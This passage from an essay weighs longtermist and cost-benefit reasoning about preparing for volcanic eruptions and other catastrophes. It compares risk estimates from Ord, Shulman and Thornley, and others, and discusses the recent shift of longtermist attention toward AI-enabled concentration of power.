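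Civilisation might collapse and never recover. Hunger might start a war between nuclear powers, or bring to power a dictator whom nobody ever removes. Even a country whose institutions survived would have emptied its grain stores and spent its money, so it would be less ready for the next shock.

Ord calls anything that raises existential risk in this indirect way a "risk factor". He took the idea from health researchers, who count the harm done by particular diseases, such as cancer, but also ask how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord similarly asks how much existential risk would fall if there were no chance of a war between great powers this century. Shulman and Thornley treat climate change as a risk factor too, because it could worsen conflicts between countries, drive people towards risky technological fixes and leave them more vulnerable to other catastrophes.

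We can ask the same question about eruptions. An eruption with Tambora's effect on climate has about a 15 percent chance of happening this century. If it raised the chance of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point, through war or the breakdown of governments, such eruptions would add 0.15 points to this century's existential risk, or about 1 in 670. That is fifteen times the 1 in 10,000 that Ord gives for super-eruptions, but it depends on the assumed one-point increase, which is largely guesswork.

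To match Ord's 10 percent for AI, though, the eruption would have to raise the risk by 67 percentage points, which is absurd. Matching the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would take a rise of only 2.5 points, but even that is hard to reconcile with their estimate of 1 percent for the risk of extinction from all causes. Treating ordinary large eruptions as risk factors could therefore place them well above the rare giant ones, but still far below AI.

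The 1815 eruption of Tambora is mild evidence that such disasters do little to raise the risk of war between great powers. Famine and riots followed, but the great powers of Europe did not fight each other again until the Crimean War, almost forty years later. However, they had no nuclear weapons, so a similar famine today could end much worse.

### Would survivors rebuild?

Few people have studied what would happen after a collapse. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, 80,000 Hours points out that no university has a department for the subject, and that governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which they probably no longer exist.

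Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, looked at whether the survivors of various catastrophes would die out within decades, and is fairly optimistic that they would not. As Wiblin and Harris (2021) summarise her research, catastrophes usually affect some regions much less than others, and as few as 300 survivors might be enough to restore the population. At a growth rate of 1 percent a year, 300 people would become 8 billion in about 1,700 years, which is very short compared with the million years that a typical mammal species lasts.

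It also helps if survivors are scattered. Suppose they live in 80 separate groups and each group has a 90 percent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. But a winter lasting several years would hit every group at once, so their fates would not be independent.

There is some historical evidence that societies can recover from disasters as well as survive them. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people without ending European civilisation. Hiroshima had more inhabitants by the late 1950s than before the war. After a worldwide collapse, survivors would still have domesticated crops, scrap metal and libraries, which the first farmers lacked.

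These examples are weaker than they look. Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, but a collapsed world would have nobody outside to send food or engineers. Farming began independently in several places, but the industrial revolution happened only once, so we don't know how easily people would repeat it. They would also have less coal near the surface, which is one of MacAskill's reasons for leaving coal in the ground. Rodriguez also did not estimate the chance that technology would stagnate indefinitely, or that survivors would end up in a dystopia they could not escape.

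A collapse might harm the far future even if civilisation fully recovered. *What is existential security* explains that Ord uses "existential security" for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Suppose civilisation collapses just before reaching that condition and takes a thousand years to rebuild. People would then have to invent nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and advanced AI again. If getting through that period carries a 1-in-6 existential risk each time, the chance of reaching existential security would fall from nearly 100 percent to 83 percent. This is a large loss, but it applies only if the collapse is deep enough for people to lose the technology, which a year without a summer is very unlikely to cause.

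The better people are at recovering from a volcanic eruption, the less it matters to the far future, and the weaker the longtermist case for worrying about it.

### Measures that serve both aims

Some preparations are worth having whichever outlook is right.

| Measure | Benefit for people now alive | Benefit for the far future |
|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | Catches ordinary outbreaks early | Gives warning of a virus that could end civilisation |
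| Food reserves | Prevent famine after one or two bad harvests | Make it less likely that hunger leads to war |
| Foods that need little sunlight | Small, except after a severe eruption or nuclear war | Keep societies working through a long winter |
| Sturdier power grids | Shorter blackouts after storms and cyberattacks | Prevent one disaster from setting off another |
| Seismometers and evacuation plans | Save people who live near volcanoes | Very small |
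| Refuges for rebuilding civilisation | Very small | Could turn a permanent collapse into a temporary one |

Disease surveillance seems most likely to serve both aims. Shulman and Thornley recommend a "Nucleic Acid Observatory" to monitor rivers and wastewater for unusual changes in genetic material. Like the wastewater monitoring that MacAskill recommends, it would detect both natural and engineered viruses. An American version would cost an estimated $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run.

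Food reserves are suited to the smaller, more likely eruptions. At the end of a season, the world usually holds cereal stocks equal to roughly 30 percent of a year's use, much of it in China. If an eruption cut harvests by a tenth for two years, those stocks could cover the shortfall, as long as governments shared them. If it halved harvests for two years, the world would need more than three times as much. Storing that much grain would be very expensive, so seaweed or protein grown from microbes might help instead. These foods do little in an ordinary bad year, which makes them closer to a purely long-term investment than grain stores are.

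Protecting a power grid against solar storms pays for itself partly by making the grid more reliable in general, because spare transformers are useful after any failure. The long-term benefit is more doubtful, because it depends on whether a blackout could push an already struggling world into war or collapse.

Greaves and Tarsney note that governments and charities already put a lot of effort into many measures with shared benefits because these measures help people now, so extra money may achieve little. The exceptions they give are long-term forecasting, which few people fund, and health systems in poor countries, many of which are severely short of money.

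### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They consider only disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people, and take their risks mainly from Ord: 10 percent for AI over the next century, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

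1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17 percent,

which comes to about 1.85 percent per decade. With a world population below 9 billion, each person's chance of dying in such a disaster would be at least 5/9. An American's risk over the next decade is therefore about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, most of it for vaccines, protective equipment and disease surveillance. The nuclear and AI measures would cost up to $10 billion each. They assume the package would lower the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation.

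American agencies put a price on safety by looking at how much people will pay, or how much extra pay they demand, for small changes in their own risk of death. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million for each life saved. That makes the package worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit at 7 percent a year:

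$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

The package passes easily. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so it passes even when nobody else counts.

Most of these assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. Combining that cut with the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate gives benefits worth over $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost.

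But the result depends more on Ord's estimates than it appears to. A cut of 0.1 percentage points removes about a twentieth of a 1.85 percent risk. If the true risk is ten times lower and the package still removes a twentieth of it, the benefit falls to about $65 billion on the cautious assumptions and $160 billion on the generous ones, and the package would fail the cost-benefit test on both.

Shulman and Thornley make a more secure argument about Covid in a footnote. One estimate puts the pandemic's total cost to the United States at $16 trillion. At that cost, the country should be willing to pay $32 billion a year to lower the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Pandemics as bad as Covid have occurred about once a century, a 1 percent chance each year, so the measures would need to prevent one in five. They think this is easily achievable, and their pandemic measures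 cost slightly less than $32 billion a year. The argument doesn't depend on engineered viruses or the chance of extinction. It is a good argument for preparing for natural disease, and it comes from two supporters of longtermist goals.

Shulman and Thornley do not apply the method to eruptions, where it gives a much less stable answer. Suppose an eruption like Tambora would kill 10 million people, and Americans would die in proportion to their share of the world's population. With a 1.6 percent chance of such an eruption per decade, preventing a tenth of the American deaths would be worth about $230 million a year on the cautious assumptions, six times the present volcano budget. But famine mostly kills the poor. If only one in a thousand of the dead were American, the justified sum would fall to about $6 million a year, well below the present budget. A government that counts only its own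 citizens will undervalue protection against disasters that mostly kill people elsewhere. Shulman and Thornley see a case for counting foreigners too, as the Biden administration did when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions.

### What longtermism adds

If cost-benefit analysis already supports vaccines, surveillance and AI safety, longtermists have less left to recommend to governments. Shulman and Thornley's main remaining example is refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. They call refuges "pure longtermist goods". Refuges would save only a tiny share of people now alive, so cost-benefit analysis would justify spending almost nothing on them.

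They think governments should pay for such things only as far as citizens want them to. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 each per year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Persuasion might raise that amount. In one survey, 23 percent of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. The share rose to 50 percent when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

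Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, because the best measures would already be funded and the rest would overlap with them. In their example, engineered viruses have a 10 percent chance of escaping into the population and, if they do, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and better surveillance would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point. The example shows how returns can fall, but its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how fast returns fall for real spending.

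### Do the two outlooks ever disagree?

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, goes further and says longtermism "pretty rarely" leads to different conclusions from thoughtful short-term thinking. If AI or an engineered virus might kill everyone in the next few decades, people have enough reason to prevent it without thinking about the year 30,000. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* likewise treats existential risk as important without relying on any grand philosophy.

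Alexander had to work quite hard to find a case where longtermism conflicts with concern for present people. He imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1 percent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option does as much good as saving 100 million lives. Someone who counts only present people would be indifferent, while a longtermist would strongly prefer to prevent the war. But nobody ever gets the chance to lift a billion people out of poverty for certain. In a more realistic comparison, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world saves 7,000 present lives in expectation, about as many as $30 million would save through the best health charities. Alexander thinks that $30 million spent on existential risk could probably achieve much more than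 a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world.

Whether Alexander is right depends on the danger. To match the health charities, $30 million has to lower the risk by one in a million. If $1 billion removes 1 percent of the risk from AI, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, $30 million lowers a 0.1 percent risk by only 0.3 in a million, but lowers Ord's 10 percent by 30 in a million. It matches the charities when the risk is about 0.33 percent, slightly below the superforecasters' estimate. For asteroids, Alexander's claim fails. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $30 million spent on finding the remaining large ones falls short of one in a million by a factor of about 12 million, so only someone who counts a vast number of future people would pay for it to prevent extinction.

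MacAskill replied to Alexander that any agreement between the two outlooks is "fragile". Spending on reducing existential risk could grow until the best opportunities were gone, or new evidence could show that the risk this century is low. People who had joined the cause only to save their own lives would then have no reason to stay. Some might even want to speed up AI development, if they thought AI could make them immortal and judged the danger small enough to accept.

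### When saving millions competes with preventing extinction

Concern for the far future conflicts with preparing for lesser disasters when a government must choose between saving many people for certain and slightly lowering the risk of extinction. Suppose it could either prevent a famine that would kill 5 million people or spend the same money reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. Preventing the famine would save about six times as many people now alive, but anyone who expects more than 50 billion future lives should choose to reduce the risk, unless the famine would do lasting damage. If preventing the famine also made existential catastrophe 1 in 10,000 less likely, for example by avoiding a war, it would save more people now alive and more lives overall.

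The two outlooks already differ in this way over nuclear war. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is fifty times as likely this century as one that causes an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley conclude that a strong longtermist with a fixed budget would probably move some money from work on nuclear war to work on AI and pandemics. The same reasoning is a stronger argument against preparing for eruptions, because an even smaller share of them would do permanent damage.

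How often people would face such choices depends on how demanding longtermism is. Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal version from an expansive one. Under the minimal version, philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. This might take less than 2 percent of the world's income and not affect most decisions. Under the expansive version, many other kinds of action also greatly improve the far future, and effects on it determine which option is best in nearly every decision. This would remain true even if more than half the world's income went to long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney think the usual arguments support only the minimal version.

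They use a simple model to show how much the two can differ. The world spends about 0.001 percent of its income on existential risk, or $1 billion a year, and can divide its income between that and present consumption. The value of another dollar falls in inverse proportion to the amount already spent. If another dollar spent on existential risk now does 10 times as much good as giving it to somebody who lives on $500 a year, the best share to spend on it is about 0.25 percent of world income. If the dollar does 10,000 times as much good, the best share is 71 percent, which would leave each person about $3,570 a year to live on.

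If longtermism took 0.25 percent, governments could still easily fund every volcano observatory and grain store anyone has proposed. If it took 71 percent, everything else would have to compete for the remaining 29 percent. Greaves and Tarsney describe a bleak world of this kind, with little healthcare and food production cut to the minimum. Asteroid detection and deflection is one of its largest industries, so even extreme longtermism would not ignore natural threats to survival, though it would ignore disasters that kill a great many people without threatening humanity's survival.

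They think another future is somewhat more plausible, in which the best way to reduce existential risk, after a modest amount of direct spending, might be to make societies well governed, prosperous, educated and happy. In that case, even expansive longtermists would want to prevent famines, because countries cooperate badly when their people are hungry and frightened.

### From extinction to power and values

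Some longtermists have recently become less concerned with extinction. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observes that people who would once have worked on preventing extinction now often worry that a small group could use AI to take power permanently. She suggests that this is partly because AI systems have turned out to understand human wishes better than many people feared, progress has been gradual enough for ambitious people to plan how to exploit it, and American government has got worse at restraining them. She also suspects that some of the change is fashion.

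MacAskill offered more radical reasons in the comments on her post. He thinks there is a less than 1 percent chance that something happens by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He thinks an AI that took control from humanity would settle space itself, and that if a virus killed everyone, another intelligent species would probably evolve. But he thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance of an event that meaningfully changes how good the long-term future is. In a survey he ran at a meeting in February, a tiny sample of 16 respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first and biological risk fifth among nine causes, which did not include natural disasters. MacAskill says that AI safety still gets perhaps ten to a hundred times as much money and labour as work on concentrated power.

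*Beyond Existential Risk* sets out the idea behind this shift in a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. If an action changes P to P′ and K to K′, its total benefit is

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

The part before the plus sign is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, which is the aim of work to prevent extinction. The rest is the benefit of making the future better if humanity survives.

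Preparing for a natural disaster could raise both the chance that humanity survives and the value of its future if it does. As an invented example, suppose the chance of survival is 80 percent and the future is worth 100 if humanity survives. Suppose also that better food reserves raise the chance of survival by 1 in 10,000, which is worth 0.01, and remove a 1-in-1,000 chance that a famine leads to a lasting dictatorship, which would make the future 20 percent less valuable. Removing that risk adds 0.02 to the value of the future if humanity survives, which is worth about 0.016 given the 80 percent chance of survival. Most of the benefit therefore comes from preventing the lasting harm of a famine that humanity would have survived.

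The new outlook therefore makes extinction-level natural disasters matter less. MacAskill thinks that even if an asteroid killed every human, another civilisation would probably arise on Earth eventually. But the new outlook gives longtermists a better reason than before to care about survivable disasters, provided these can change who holds power. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a dictator who at first secures power for only ten years, uses that time to gain another twenty, and by then has AI that can keep him in power indefinitely. A government that took emergency powers during a famine or pandemic could follow the same path.

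That would require the disaster to come at a critical moment. Over any twenty years, the chance of an eruption with Tambora's effect on climate is about 3 percent, and the chance of a natural pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza is about 5 percent, or 15 percent if new diseases emerge three times as often. Most such disasters would not produce a dictator, and ambitious people can seize power without a disaster. Hutchinson also doubts that today's actions have predictable effects over very long periods, since most changes fade within centuries. If she is right, the political damage from a famine would probably fade too.

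So the shift is unlikely to bring volcanologists much longtermist money. Someone who feared that a disaster would lead to permanent tyranny would probably give volcano monitoring a much lower priority than laws that end emergency powers after a fixed time.
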